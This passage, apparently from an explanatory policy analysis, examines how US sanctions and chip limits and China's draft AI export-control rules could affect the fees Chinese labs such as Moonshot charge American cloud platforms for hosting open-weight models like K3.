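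Treasury sanctions could end the fee. Blocking sanctions on Moonshot, the strictest kind, would require Americans to freeze any of its property they hold and stop doing business with it. Amazon couldn't sign an agreement with Moonshot or rent servers to it, and hosts that had already signed, presumably including Fireworks, would have to stop paying. Goldman would have to stop working on Moonshot's share listing. Milder Treasury sanctions, which only stop Americans from buying a company's securities, would hurt the listing but not the fee.

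If Washington imposed blocking sanctions on Moonshot, Moonshot's licence would still require large hosts to sign an agreement that US law forbade. A cloud could keep selling K3 without paying and argue that nobody owns the weights. But it would be breaking Moonshot's terms and risking enforcement by the Treasury, so most clouds would probably drop the model. A host with less than $20 million in revenue needs no agreement, but it would still have to ask its lawyers whether running K3 counted as dealing with Moonshot.

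Washington doesn't appear to have imposed either measure on Moonshot by early December. The company was still selling access through Amazon's marketplace on 1 December, which blocking sanctions would have prohibited. It could still have been on the Entity List, because listed companies can sell their products. In June, the Commerce Department held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre.

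Even the threat of US sanctions makes a deal less attractive to a cloud platform. The platform could insist on the right to stop paying if Washington imposed them, but it would still have to move its customers to another model at short notice.

### Fewer chips make hosts more useful

US chip restrictions make the fee more valuable to a lab. The Russian technology site CNews reported in October that some Chinese developers had rented computing power abroad to use chips they couldn't import. A US rule in November restricted this kind of remote access, and Moonshot reportedly gave up its $150 million Indonesian deal as a result. Adding a lab to the Entity List would make chips even harder for it to get.

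A lab with a 15 per cent margin breaks even on a 7.5 per cent share if it could have served half of the host's customers itself. If a shortage would have limited it to a tenth of them, it breaks even on 1.5 per cent.

A chip shortage also slows the lab's research. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind because of it. If chip limits keep Chinese labs from matching their rivals, cloud platforms will have less reason to pay for the labs' models.

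### China's tiered approach

Beijing has good reasons to let labs publish weights. Developers around the world can then improve Chinese models, and Chinese chipmakers can design their products to run them. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can also use a model offline, without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off. But nobody can recall the weights after publication.

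Chinese scholars have proposed controls that depend on how sensitive a model is. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels, according to Cheung and Wang. For basic technology, labs would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Labs would generally not publish anything that bore directly on national security.

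This was still a proposal when Cheung and Wang wrote about it in August, although the Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which takes a similar approach but is less strict on open models.

Only one of the announcement's two parts is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The ministries also proposed adding these technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The consultation on that proposal closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed, and a Reuters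 source expected approval by the end of the year.

Under the draft, a lab would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or worldwide use.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold; the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. But K3 and Qwen3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) implied that size counts only if the lab also trained the model on sensitive Chinese data, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists training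 data and size as separate grounds.

The ranking test is the hardest to predict, because the ministries didn't name a ranking. If they accept OpenRouter's ranking, a small, cheap model could need a licence just because it is popular.

### Do labs have to register open weights and paid licences?

Companies must register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or let a foreign company take control of it. The Ministry of Commerce can require registration in other cases. The requirement also covers exports that were under way on 16 October.

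Publishing weights for anyone to download isn't one of the named cases, but labs seem to register it anyway. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, then open-sourced their models and licensed them for use abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this approval, which is too strong. Registration lets the ministry see what companies are exporting and is separate from a licence, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explained in November.

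Weights that were already public, such as K3's, are exempt under the draft. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week after the announcement, and the business magazine Inc. Russia wrote at the time that nobody knew whether the new rules would apply to its weights. The draft would cover them, because the model has well over 2 trillion weights and they weren't yet public. Moonshot presumably registered the release, as DeepSeek and MiniMax had done. It published the weights by its deadline of 4 November.

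Paid licences fall more clearly within the registration requirement, because a hosting agreement authorises an American cloud to use Chinese technology abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example, and warn that a lab can export technology without giving up ownership of it.

But a host that pays for K3 is buying permission to sell something it can already download. The Ministry of Commerce exempts technology that has become public through "open-source" release. K3's licence is not strictly open source, but ChinaTalk takes the exemption to include open weights. That is the more natural reading, because a licensing rule can't keep a published file inside China. If so, a licence that only permits hosting K3 probably doesn't need registration.

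The draft does cover extras such as unpublished methods for making a model run faster, which a lab might well give to a partner, and weights that a host receives before the public does. Together AI's partnership with Moonshot makes it a launch platform for all of Moonshot's future open-weight models, so any early copies sent to Together would probably need registration now and a licence later. A lab could avoid this by publishing first and helping its partners afterwards, but the partners would lose their head start over other hosts.

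Registration also gives Beijing information about the market that outsiders lack. A company has to name the recipient and the country, describe the intended use and estimate the value of the export, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). If Moonshot registered a deal with Amazon, the ministry would learn roughly what Amazon had agreed to pay.

### How limits on releases would shrink the fee

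The draft would make some ways of selling abroad easier than others. The table shows how it would apply to a model that passes one of the three tests, based on the Ministry of Commerce's published answers to reporters.

| How the lab supplies the model abroad | Export licence under the draft | Could the lab earn a hosting fee? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own API, app or website | None | No |
| Its own servers abroad | Automatic | No |
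| Publishing the weights | Automatic before release, none afterwards | Yes |
| Sending unpublished weights to a foreign cloud | Ordinary | Yes |

Beijing would thus make it easiest for a lab to sell access to models on its own computers, but US chip restrictions make that business the hardest to expand. A lab under pressure from both governments would have plenty of foreign customers but too few chips to serve them, and would find it harder to send its best weights to companies with spare chips.

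How much harder it would be to release a model depends on how quickly labs could get an automatic licence. The Ministry of Commerce suggested that a lab could release a model almost as soon as it reported it. Colville points out in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A similar wait would be tolerable. Moonshot published K3's weights six working days after launching the model, and K3.1 Pro's after eight, so it would only have to apply slightly before launch.

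A long delay would be expensive for the lab because models go out of date quickly. Suppose hosts could sell $20 million of access a month for five months before a better model arrived. A 30 per cent fee would earn the lab $30 million. If officials delayed the release of the weights by two months, the lab would earn $18 million.

If officials refused a release, there would be no fee for that model unless they let the lab send the weights privately to selected clouds. Colville expects Beijing to monitor releases more than obstruct them, since open models are central to its AI strategy. But he notes that the ministries would gain the power to delay or block any release. In 2025 China disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by issuing export licences slowly.

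Goldman expected labs to charge only for their best models, which are also the ones most likely to meet the draft's size or ranking test. Labs could try to stay just below 2 trillion weights, as ChinaTalk suggests, but a model good enough to charge for might still meet the ranking test by reaching a top ten. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, so the size test will probably cover more top models over time.

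### Should American companies pay?

For officials who see Chinese labs as a threat, the fee is worse than free hosting because it pays for a rival's research. A 30 per cent share of $1 billion in American sales would roughly match what MiniMax spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. Sarah Heck, a policy executive at Anthropic, said that Chinese theft of American models created "serious national security risks". Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping K3 out of American clouds, but the fee would fund Chinese research whether or not Moonshot copied Fable.

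Stopping the payments wouldn't necessarily stop Americans from using the model. In Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the publication's technology editor argues that governments can't stop software at the border and should strengthen their own defences instead. Many companies want a cheaper model. DoorDash, for example, gives some of its simpler tasks to Kimi. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google have also publicly supported open models, and all three benefit when customers run them on American chips or clouds.

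Hosting in the United States also has a security advantage, because customers' prompts can stay with an American company. If Washington made hosting agreements impossible but didn't restrict Moonshot's own API, some customers would send their data directly to Moonshot. Moonshot would earn more revenue from them, though perhaps less profit, because it would have to pay for the chips.

The Chinese government rejects the premise that its labs depend on stolen technology. Its commerce ministry called the sanctions threats a form of "AI hegemony" and said they had no factual or legal grounds, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese commentators such as the economist Liu Gang see cloud platforms' interest in K3 as proof that foreign customers want it. They are right about the demand, but an American platform also has to consider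 whether it will still be allowed to pay Moonshot a year after signing.
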